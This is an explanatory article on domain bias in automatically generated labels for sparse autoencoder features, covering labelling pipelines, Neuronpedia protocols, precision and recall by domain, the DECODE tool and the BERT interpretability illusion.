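# Domain bias in automatically generated labels for neural network features

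## How learned features get their labels

Automated interpretability is a branch of AI research in which one language model writes descriptions of the internal parts of another. These parts are usually *features*, which are patterns of internal activity whose strength researchers can measure at every point in a text. After training, a feature has a number but no name, so researchers collect a few texts on which it is strongly active and ask a second model what those texts have in common. The answer, often just a few words, becomes the feature's *label*. *Domain bias* is a label's tendency to describe the kind of text in that small collection, such as court rulings or football reports, when the feature responds to something more general.

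### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer recomputes these numbers, called the model's *activations*, using the surrounding text. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined Google's Gemma-2-9b, in which the list has 3,584 entries. Each layer also contains a feed-forward network, which expands the list and passes every entry through a nonlinear function. A *neuron* is one of these intermediate entries. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as firing when its value is positive.

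Interpreting a model by noting what makes each neuron fire rarely works well. In Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, for example, one neuron in a small model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and no short phrase covers all four. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* gives one hypothesis about the cause, *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, meaning its own mixture of neurons. If this is correct, the network does contain interpretable units, but inspecting single neurons will not reveal them.

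A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate, much smaller network that researchers train to recover those directions. It takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries, encodes it as a longer vector $f$, and then decodes $f$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x}(f) = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The vector $f$ has $M$ entries, where $M$ is much larger than $n$, and each entry is the activation of one feature. The matching column of $W_{dec}$ is that feature's direction. The function $\sigma$ makes $f$ sparse by setting most entries to zero. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use a version that zeroes every entry below a threshold, with a separate threshold for each feature, and train the SAE to minimise

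$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

The first term measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the activation. The second counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each. The SAE therefore has to reconstruct the activation at each token using only a few features from a large dictionary.

Dictionaries have grown quickly. In 2023, Anthropic reported more than 4,000 features from a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer model (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, *Towards Monosemanticity*). Kim and colleagues put the typical size today at 16,384 to 262,144 features, and the largest SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 have about a million. Each of these figures is for one SAE, which covers one layer. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public release from Alibaba's Qwen team, includes a separate SAE for every layer of seven models. One of those models has 64 layers with about 80,000 features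 each, or more than five million in total.

### From snippets to a label

No team can label five million features by hand. Automatic labelling goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), who used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the work that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly; a little over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. Later that year, Bricken and colleagues applied the method to SAE features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) then built an open-source pipeline for labelling millions of features, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

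Their pipeline starts by running a corpus through the *subject model*, the model whose features need labels, and recording the activation of every feature on every token. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public collection of training text. Corpora can be smaller. For one feature of Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each, about 2.1 million tokens in total, from a collection called the Pile.

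Next, the program selects the snippets that will serve as evidence for each feature, called *activating examples*. The simplest rule keeps the snippets with the highest activation. Paulo and colleagues instead draw 40 snippets, each 32 tokens long, from across the range of activation strengths. One of their example features is active on snippets containing "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". This step excludes text unrelated to the feature, such as "frozen pizzas, snacks" or "baritone Christopher Dylan". The singer's name is a *named entity*, a word or phrase that names a particular person, place, organisation, product or work. If his name had appeared in a sentence about returning to the stage, the evidence would have included it along with the verb.

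The program then marks the active tokens. Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list with one token per line, each followed by a tab and its activation. The newer pipeline, from the research group EleutherAI, keeps the running text and puts double angle brackets around the active part, as in `and he was <<over the moon>> to find`. Activation strengths can follow each snippet. The prompt includes both the marked tokens and the surrounding text.

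The prompt goes to the *explainer*, the language model that writes the label. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. It labeled the example feature "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", and added that these often indicate a return, a reversal or a shift. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives 10 to 20 tokens as the typical length, so this label is fairly long.

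The program stores the label under the feature's number, and the process may end there. Many pipelines also check the label with a *scorer*, a language model that receives the label and further snippets, such as "We needed to go back to", and predicts which of them activate the feature. The label's score measures how well these predictions match the feature's actual activations.

Labelling features has become much cheaper since 2023. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 in calls to Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. A year later, Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of writing labels, without scoring them, at $200 per million features. The procedure has also changed. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes agent-like explainers that propose a label, test it against activations and revise it. It also introduces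 a method that translates a feature's decoder direction directly into words, without using snippets. Having the explainer work from activating examples is still widespread, though, and is how Kim and colleagues described the automated process in November 2026.

### What Neuronpedia gives the explainer

Neuronpedia, which the engineer Johnny Lin created, holds activations and labels for dozens of models. It also offers several protocols for producing new labels, which differ in the evidence they give the explainer.

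The oldest method, Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, keeps the list of tokens and activations from Bills and colleagues. Its labels tend to be full phrases, such as "names of people, particularly surnames or full names". Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, found that it was wordy and missed an important kind of feature, one that makes sense only through what it leads the model to write next. A list of the tokens on which such a feature is active does not show this effect. A variant from May 2025, Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits*, therefore adds *promoted tokens*, the output tokens that a feature makes more likely. They are computed by multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that converts the subject model's final activations into scores for the next token.

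Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* protocol, which Lin announced in June 2025, gives the explainer a 24-token window around the peak in each activating text, the most active token by itself, a separate list of the tokens that come immediately after the peaks, and the ten tokens the feature promotes most strongly. Lin's examples come from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reconstruct a sublayer's output from its input. The old protocol had described one transcoder feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code. The feature's promoted tokens were all cities, and the new protocol labeled it "cities". Another feature's label changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8" because the only token that followed its peaks was the number 8. Lin said the protocol might do worse on subtle patterns that run over longer texts because it relies so heavily on lists of tokens, though he had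 not yet found a case.

Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* gives the explainer much the same evidence with fewer instructions, leaving more to its judgement. The explainer's reasoning is visible for one feature of Gemma 3 27B because the explainer (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model) returned all of it instead of a label of 3 to 20 words, and the site stored the full output. The most active tokens included "Lookout", "something", "locked" and "DIAG", the following tokens included "has" and "must", and the promoted tokens came from several scripts. The explainer tried one theory after another without success.

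Another worked example on Neuronpedia concerns a feature that is active inside titles of books, films and television series. The feature is most active on the tokens "Importance", "Everywhere", "Kill" and "Years", whose connection is clear only from the full snippets, such as "To Kill a Mockingbird" and "One Hundred Years of Solitude". Every title in the list is a named entity, and in this case the explainer needs the names to identify what the tokens have in common.

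### What people do with labels

People use labels mainly to find features. Neuronpedia lets visitors search more than 50 million features and other vectors by how similar their labels are to a query. A search for "deception" will therefore miss a relevant feature if its label is misleading. The site's other search can still find it, because it runs a text through the model and ranks the features that activate.

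Steering a model often begins with a search for the right feature. Researchers then add a multiple of that feature's direction to the activations while the model is writing, which strengthens or suppresses whatever the feature represents. The Qwen team distinguishes two ways of finding the feature. Researchers can compare activations on texts with and without the desired property, which requires no labels, or they can search the labels, which is quicker when there are very many features.

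A circuit graph is a diagram of the features that contributed to a particular output and how each influenced the next. Most of the graph's meaning comes from the feature labels. According to Lin, users had generated almost 5,000 of these graphs on Neuronpedia by mid-June 2025. Readers see a feature's label when they hover over its node, and those who accept the labels without checking them can form a coherent account of the model's reasoning in which several steps are mislabeled.

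Auditors want to know whether a model contains something dangerous. In 2023, OpenAI described detecting safety problems in its largest models, before and after deployment, as a long-term aim. Kim and colleagues designed their tool for specialists who check features ahead of a safety audit. Labels can also help describe differences between classes of documents, a use that has little to do with the model. If a feature is active far more often in one class than in another, it may point to a real difference between them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* treats features as a source of such hypotheses, with the labels supplying the wording.

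All these readers apply the label to texts that the explainer never received. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) spells out the implied claim that the neuron activates on all inputs that refer to the concept in the label and on no others. By that standard, even the most confident labels from Bills and colleagues had high error rates. Each label also rests on little evidence. Forty snippets of 32 tokens total 1,280 tokens, about one in every 7,800 in the corpus that Paulo and colleagues searched, and that corpus is a tiny sample of what a model may encounter. Human checks add little. The three specialists who tested the tool of Kim and colleagues each spent about two hours labelling and reached a final verdict by hand on 88, 85 and 106 of the 16,384 features.

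A label is therefore best understood as a prediction. OpenAI warned in its announcement that even high-scoring labels might do very poorly on texts unlike those used to generate them, since the labels only describe a correlation. Neuronpedia has two competing labels for the first neuron of GPT-2 Small, both from the token and activation protocol. GPT-4 Turbo wrote "words that indicate personal names or locations". GPT-5 wrote "mentions of a specific NBA player", together with a remark about repeated numerals. A page of Portuguese village names should activate the neuron according to the first label but not the second. The site lists no score for either label.

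## What it means for a label to be biased toward a domain

A feature might be active wherever a text compares a new result with earlier ones, as in "the fastest marathon ever run in Boston", "the highest close since 2007" and "the warmest July since measurements began". If the snippets with the highest activation happen to be race results and match reports, the explainer might label the feature "sports records". That label would work well on the sports pages of a newspaper but fail on the business and weather pages, where the feature is also active.

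Researchers ran into this problem before they applied SAEs to language models. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) looked for the meaning of neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a Google language model. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, some described characters producing a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each dataset suggested a clear label, but the three labels differed. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguished *global concepts*, which become more common along a direction everywhere in the model's activation space, from *dataset-level concepts*, which do so only among texts like those in one dataset.

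### Precision and recall within a domain

We can define the error exactly by treating the feature and the label as functions that return yes or no for any text $x$. Let $F(x)=1$ when the feature's activation on $x$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and let $L(x)=1$ when $x$ fits the label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* sets the threshold at zero and treats a label as a set of strings. The label "years between 2000 and 2003", for example, stands for "2001", "the year before 2002" and infinitely many other strings, so any test can cover only a sample of them.

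Within a domain $D$, let $n_D(F)$ be the number of texts on which the feature is active, $n_D(L)$ the number that fit the label, and $n_D(F,L)$ the number that do both. Precision, recall and their harmonic mean, the F1 score, are then

$$P_D = \frac{n_D(F,L)}{n_D(L)} \qquad R_D = \frac{n_D(F,L)}{n_D(F)} \qquad F1_D = \frac{2\,n_D(F,L)}{n_D(F)+n_D(L)}$$

Let $E$ be the domain that supplied the explainer's evidence. The label is domain-biased if $F1_E$ is high and $F1_D$ is lower in some other domain $D$ where the feature is also active. The difference between the two scores measures the bias. The acceptable difference depends on how the label is used. Someone browsing features can tolerate a larger difference than someone building an alarm.

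Suppose the record feature is active on 100 texts in a corpus, 60 about sport, 25 about finance and 15 about climate. The label "sports records" fits 60 sports texts, 57 of which activate the feature, so precision, recall and F1 in sport are all 0.95. In finance and climate, no text fits the label, so precision is undefined and recall and F1 are zero. Over the whole corpus, precision is still 0.95 and recall is 0.57. A label that missed 43 activating texts spread evenly across the three domains would have the same overall recall, so the bias is visible only in the figures for each domain.

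Published evaluations of labels usually pool texts from all domains. For 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. On average, the labels missed half of the activating texts in the test, but these figures do not show whether the misses clustered in particular domains.

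A label can also be too narrow without being biased toward a domain. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67, because it misses the cat. "Animal" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.5. "Sports records" is too narrow, like "dog", but it counts as domain bias because the texts it misses belong to fields that a researcher could have defined before looking at the feature.

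Low agreement in a domain can also come from the feature itself. If the record feature were active on only half of the climate records, even the label "comparisons with an earlier record" would score lower there. A gap between domains is therefore a failure of the label only if different wording would narrow it; otherwise it is a failure of the feature.

### Four situations that resemble domain bias

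The table compares domain bias with four other situations, using variants of the same example.

| Situation | The feature is active on | Label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain bias | Records in sport, finance and climate | "sports records" | High in sport, zero in finance and climate |
| Feature limited to sport | Records in sport | "sports records" | High in sport; no activations to predict elsewhere |
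| Label omits the limit | Records in sport | "comparisons with an earlier record" | High in sport; false predictions in finance and climate |
| Unrelated meanings | Sports records, bread recipes and web addresses | "sports records" | High in sport; misses the recipes and addresses |
| Label too broad | Records in sport, finance and climate | "reports containing figures" | High recall and low precision everywhere |

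If the feature activates only on sports texts, the label "sports records" is correct, and deleting "sports" would make it worse. A domain word in a label therefore does not prove bias. The feature's restriction to sport may still indicate a defect in the SAE. One known cause is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, stays inactive on algebra because a more specific algebra feature is active instead. Similarly, the record feature could stay inactive on finance texts because a separate feature for stock-market highs is active.

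Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, detect unreliable features without using labels. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples of a feature, asked for ten similar texts and counted how many activated the feature. In an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, they tested 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitations do not explain the failures, since human judges found 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples. However, the method cannot measure the range of domains in which a feature is active. If all 15 examples come from sport, the new texts will too, so they will not show whether the feature is also active in finance.

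Unrelated meanings are harder to tell from domain bias. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, grade a label on four measures:

- *Clarity* is high if texts that a language model writes from the label activate the feature more than random texts do.
- *Responsiveness* is high if natural texts containing the concept activate it more than other natural texts do.
- *Purity* is high if strong activations occur only on the concept.
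- *Faithfulness* is high if changing the feature's activation makes the subject model write about the concept more often.

These measures can expose a bad label on a good feature. One feature responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its label was "belt". Clarity was low because texts about belts did not activate the feature, while responsiveness and purity stayed high. Another label captured its feature's main concept but had low purity, and Puri and colleagues concluded that the feature was polysemantic. The label "sports records" would probably score similarly, because new sports texts would activate the feature and the finance texts among its strong activations would lower purity.

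Testing a feature on text from a new domain can show whether it has one general meaning or several unrelated ones. If the feature responds to comparisons with an earlier record, it should also be active on "the longest hospital waits since 2010", but there is no reason to expect this if its meanings are unrelated. For features with several meanings, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that produces several descriptions instead of one.

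*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports real labels with these ambiguities. A feature of Llama 3.1 8B was labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" but was also active on "exposure" in a sentence about photography. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the feature combines several concepts or the label is wrong. A wrong label seems the simpler explanation, since the label "the word 'exposure'" would fit every case they show, though they show only a few. Another feature, labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was active in "cup of poison" and "We drank poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone, so the label seems to name the usual subject of the texts rather than the phrasing that activates the feature.

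A label that is too broad covers a feature's activating texts equally well in every domain. For example, "Reports containing figures" covers nearly all the activating texts in sport, finance and climate, but it also covers thousands of texts on which the feature is inactive. It would fit many other features equally well.

### Which activations settle the concept

Whether a label counts as biased can depend on the threshold $\theta$. Suppose the record feature has an activation of about 9 in sport and 2 in nine other fields. The label "sports records" is badly biased if the threshold is zero, but accurate if the threshold is 5, because the feature then counts as inactive outside sport. Any finding of domain bias should therefore state its threshold. The label "comparisons with an earlier record, strongest in sport" would avoid the problem by describing both levels of activation.

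If a feature's meaning changes with activation strength, no single label clearly names its concept. Suppose strong activations occur only on sports records and weak ones on any superlative, including "the largest lake in Finland". Then "sports records" describes the strong activations and "superlatives" describes all of them, and it is unclear which is the feature's concept.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues for counting all of a feature's activations. One of its examples is the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic rated the text at this feature's median activation as unrelated to the bridge. The post estimates, by eye from a graph, that less than 10% of the activations were strong enough to fit the name. It compares naming a feature after its strongest examples to calling water "the drowning liquid". It also warns that if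 a "code error" feature is weakly active on much correct code, using it to detect errors would produce false alarms at a low threshold and miss real errors at a high one.

A commenter on the post defended giving more weight to strong activations, because removing them harms the model's predictions more than removing weak ones. The commenter proposed dividing the total activation on texts about the bridge by the total activation on all texts. If a feature has an activation of 9 on each of 100 sports texts and 1 on each of 400 other texts, sports texts make up 20% of the texts that activate it but 69% of its total activation. The commenter also accepted that weak activations matter, since the model may use them in other computations.

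*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) argues that a feature's concept depends on both the inputs that activate it and how it changes the model's output. One feature in the paper is active mainly on texts about competition in business and finance, and it makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone. Using a feature's effects also avoids one source of domain bias, because researchers can compute the tokens it promotes without choosing a corpus that might favour one domain.

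A feature's inputs and effects often suggest different concepts, though. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores each feature using the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. The *input score* is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most that appear in this list. The *output score* measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the listed tokens. Across 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, few scored high on both. Input scores were high in early layers and output scores in late ones. One feature in layer 22 promoted "hair" and had an output score of 0.81 but an input score of zero. "Hair" is therefore a good label for steering the model but a poor one for identifying where the feature is active.

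The right standard for judging a label therefore depends on how the label will be used. Domain bias concerns the texts that activate a feature, so the test for it must be based on activations at a stated threshold. The effects of intervening on the feature can provide supporting evidence. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the "exposure" feature, Llama stopped using the word "exposure" in a passage about camera settings, which is a second sign that the label about hazards was too narrow.

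### DECODE and the source of a failure

Kim and colleagues designed the tool DECODE to trace a bad label to its source, which may be an explainer that missed a pattern in good evidence or an SAE that produced a feature with no pattern to find. They applied it to 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma-2-9b. For each feature, the tool shows 20 activating examples, five from each of four bands of activation strength, and labels from three explainers: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

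An expert works in three stages. First, the expert compares pairs of similar features to find any that divide a concept arbitrarily. In one pair, a feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated the other feature. Each label looked accurate until the expert saw the two side by side. Second, the expert judges whether the labels match the examples. Third, the expert identifies what went wrong if they do not. A classifier learns from these decisions and sorts the features that the expert did not inspect. The table gives the final counts for the three experts.

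| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | The labels match the examples | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed Context | The explainers overlooked a shared topic, domain or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Missed Syntax | The explainers overlooked a surface pattern, such as a prefix | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Noisy Activation | The SAE feature has no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
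| Incoherent Splitting | The SAE divided one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

All three experts attributed most failures to the SAE, and only 5% to 9% of features fell into the two explainer categories. The smaller counts are uncertain because each expert assigned Missed Context by hand to only two or three features, and the classifier assigned the rest. To check accuracy, one of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 independently labelled 233 features, and the researcher decided the final categories. Compared with those final labels, the experts' manual decisions had an average F1 across the five categories of 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's had 0.23 to 0.29. Kim and colleagues accept that the method cannot reliably separate Missed Context from Missed Syntax.

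The large Noisy Activation count is better supported, because all three experts arrived at similar numbers. Fixed rules based on the labels' scores classed 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as Well-Explained, a mistake the experts made much less often. Some of these features may still have a meaning. Kim and colleagues suggest that polysemantic features, and features best understood through their effect on the output, may deserve their own category.

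DECODE has no category for domain bias. Its Missed Context category is closer to the opposite, since it covers labels that leave out a domain the examples share. The label "comparisons with an earlier record" would fall under Missed Context if the feature were active only in sport. By contrast, "sports records" adds a domain that the feature's activating texts do not all share. An expert who saw finance and climate snippets among the 20 examples would probably reject "sports records", but one who saw only sports snippets would mark it Well-Explained. That category is the largest in the table, so it may include biased labels that experts could not detect from the examples they saw.

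This risk remains even when the explainers agree. DECODE treats agreement as a sign of reliability, as researchers do when they code interviews separately and compare results. The tool splits the labels into phrases and groups those with similar meanings. A group gets no credit if its phrases come from one explainer, half credit for two and full credit for three. If all three explainers write "sports records", the agreement score is 1. If one instead writes "comparisons with an earlier record" and the tool groups it separately, the score drops to one third, even though one label is now correct.

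Kim and colleagues recognise that explainers may share biases, and they add three tests of how well each label separates activating from non-activating texts. But the tests use the same pool of activating examples from Neuronpedia as the explainers. If sport dominates the pool, it can bias all three explainers and the tests. One expert read the explainers' shared phrases before the examples and later reversed three verdicts, which Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring. They did not see this effect in the two experts who studied the examples first, and they recommend that order. Reading the examples first keeps the explainers' wording from influencing an expert, but the expert can still be misled if all the examples come from sport.

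## How the choice of text corpus shapes a label

A feature can be active in many domains and still have top-activating examples from only one, if its activations are somewhat higher there. For instance, sports reporters announce records in set phrases such as "broke the all-time record", while a climate report may spread the same comparison over two sentences. If the set phrases activate a feature for record-breaking more strongly, the examples given to the explainer will come mostly from sport.

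### How strong activations concentrate in one domain

Suppose the record feature is active on 100,000 texts in a corpus, and 20,000 of them are about sport. Its activations on the sports texts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. On the other 80,000 texts, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. Among all texts with an activation above $t$, the share from sport is

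$$\text{share}(t)=\frac{0.2\,Q\left(\frac{t-6}{2}\right)}{0.2\,Q\left(\frac{t-6}{2}\right)+0.8\,Q\left(\frac{t-5}{1.5}\right)}$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. An activation of 10 is 2 standard deviations above the mean for sport and 3.33 above the mean for the other texts, so $Q$ is 0.0228 in the first case and 0.0004 in the second.

| Activation | Sports texts | Other texts | Share from sport |
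|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 20,000 | 80,000 | 20% |
| Above 6 | 10,000 | 20,200 | 33% |
| Above 8 | 3,170 | 1,820 | 64% |
| Above 10 | 455 | 34 | 93% |
| Above 12 | 27 | 0.1 | Over 99% |

In this example the spread matters more than the mean. If both groups had a mean of 5 and kept their different spreads, sport would still make up 78% of the texts above 10. If both had a standard deviation of 1.5 and kept their different means, sport would make up 69%.

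Searching a larger corpus makes the top examples less representative. If the feature were active on only 1,000 texts with the same mix of domains, the 20 strongest would include about 16 from sport and 4 from elsewhere. With 100,000 texts, the 20 strongest have activations above roughly 12.2, and the expected number of non-sports texts above that level is less than 0.1. An explainer given those 20 examples cannot distinguish the record feature from one that is active only in sport. Real activations do not follow a normal distribution, so the percentages will vary, but the domain with the longest upper tail will dominate once the cut-off is high enough. Pipelines that also sample weaker activations are less affected.

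Repeated texts make the problem worse. If forty websites carry the same agency report of a marathon record, and the feature is strongly active on it, copies of that report can fill the whole list. The pipeline in *SAEVerbalizer* therefore discards snippets that are identical apart from capital letters and spacing, and keeps up to 12 of the rest. This rule does not catch sentences built from the same template, so "Smith broke the club record with his 200th goal" and "Jones broke the club record with his 180th goal" count as two examples, although the second adds almost nothing. An explainer given a dozen such sentences may label the feature as being about goals.

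### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration that changing the corpus can change the apparent meaning of the same unit. They used four collections of English sentences:

- 164,246 questions from Quora
- 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 sentences from a random subset of Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

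The study represented each sentence by the vector of 768 numbers that BERT's last layer computes at a special token before the first word. Its "neurons" are the entries of this vector, so each neuron has one value per sentence. It also tested random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 entries.

Neuron 221 appeared to switch from song meanings to dated events. To find out how common such switches were, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top-activating sentences for a neuron, the top-activating sentences for a random direction, or a random draw from the corpus. Two annotators judged whether each set had a pattern, which could be any shared property, such as a common length or the phrase "coat of arms". They knew the corpus but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

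| Source of the ten sentences | Number | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The last row gives the rate at which people find patterns in sentences chosen without reference to any neuron. This rate is well above zero, partly because each corpus has its own recurring topics, but it is far too low to explain the first two rows. Across the four corpora, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The corpus also affected whether annotators found a pattern at all. Both annotators found one in all 14 sets of neuron sentences from the two Wikipedia corpora, but in only 3 of the 6 sets from novels.

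The top sentences for a random direction usually seemed to share a concept, as they did for a neuron, even though there was no reason to expect an arbitrary mixture of 768 numbers to represent one. A coherent list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit has the meaning the list suggests.

A few unusual sentences also served as evidence for many different neurons. In the Quora corpus, only 4,551 different questions filled the 7,680 places on the top-ten lists of all 768 neurons. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric appeared on 56 lists. The 1% of questions that lay farthest from the others in BERT's activation space took 48% of all places. The illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed that 1%, and also when they removed the most distant 10%, so these outliers cannot be its main cause.

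### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

Annotators saw different patterns in different corpora partly because each corpus covers a narrow range of English. A simple linear classifier could identify which of the four corpora a sentence came from, with high accuracy, using only the sentence's vector. The top sentences for a given direction therefore come from a different region of the vector space in each corpus. These differences between corpora do not explain why annotators saw patterns at all.

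Bolukbasi and colleagues point to *local concepts* as one source of misleading labels. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so there are clusters of sentences on topics such as mathematics, without any direction along which sentences become steadily more mathematical. If the edge of such a cluster lies far out along a neuron's direction, several of its sentences will be among the ten that activate the neuron most. An annotator will see mathematics as the pattern, although sentences further along the direction are not more mathematical.

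Unlike a local concept, a dataset-level concept has a direction that holds within one corpus, and a global concept has one that holds in every corpus. To look for both, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. They tested 915 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in every corpus. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and token showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% if the order of the groups were random. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four corpora, but this is far more than would happen by chance, so global directions do exist in BERT. The tokens that showed steady trends most often were mainly punctuation, pronouns and common verbs, though a test limited to frequent tokens would miss most specialised topics.

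The evidence for local concepts is weaker. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two sets of distances averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0004), but overlaps this small do little to show that clusters are the main source of the patterns. Some patterns probably came from the annotators themselves, who averaged from 0.56 to 1.6 reported patterns per direction.

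### From BERT neurons to SAE features

The illusion should be milder for SAE features. A BERT neuron has some activation on every sentence, so any corpus yields ten top sentences, even if none relate to what the neuron represents. An SAE feature is inactive on most text. If a corpus lacks its concept, the pipeline will probably find few or no examples, which at least avoids a confident label based on irrelevant sentences. SAE training also favors directions that are active rarely and separately, whereas the BERT neurons were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. SAE pipelines also mark the active tokens, which narrows down which part of a snippet the feature responds to.

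None of this removes the selection effect, which can occur even when a feature has a single general meaning, as long as its activations are higher in one domain. Similar failures occur in very different networks. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons of an image classifier twice, using two collections of annotated photographs, and got very different labels for 60 of them. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool-table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. A neuron that responds to both objects would explain such a pair, but the neuron's score for the other collection's concept was usually below the threshold for a strong response. The labelling method was limited to the objects annotated in each collection, so some of the disagreement may reflect the available vocabulary. An explainer that writes free text does not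 have this restriction.

There is less direct evidence about SAE features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a feature that distinguished Italian concepts from others with an AUC of 0.989. (AUC is the probability that the feature is more active on a random positive case than on a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) GPT-4o had labelled it "names of researchers and scientific authors". That label could have come from lists of authors with Italian surnames, if the feature's strongest examples were from scientific papers, but the paper does not trace the cause. The AUC comes from one dataset, and the feature could still be active on some authors from other countries.

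Some features are specific to one domain, which makes evidence from a single domain harder to interpret. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyses 722 features that a human expert had labelled. The expert labelled 101 of them "plural nouns" and noted that some of these were limited to algebra or to scientific contexts. Twenty examples of plural nouns in algebra would fit both a feature limited to algebra and one that is active on plural nouns everywhere but most strongly in algebra. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs examples of plural nouns from other kinds of text, including texts on which the feature is inactive.

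### What a more varied corpus can fix

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing interpretations on several datasets, and *N2G* (2023), which presents a method for describing neurons from their top examples, repeats the advice. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue that using a single varied corpus does much to reduce domain bias. They studied neurons whose output weights favour a particular next token, such as "go", and took each neuron's top 20 prompts from 10,000 passages in the Pile, which combines code, books, academic writing and other collections. Each of the 50 sets of prompts they checked drew on at least two of these collections, most often four. If prompts from code and novels show the same pattern, an oddity of one collection is unlikely to explain it.

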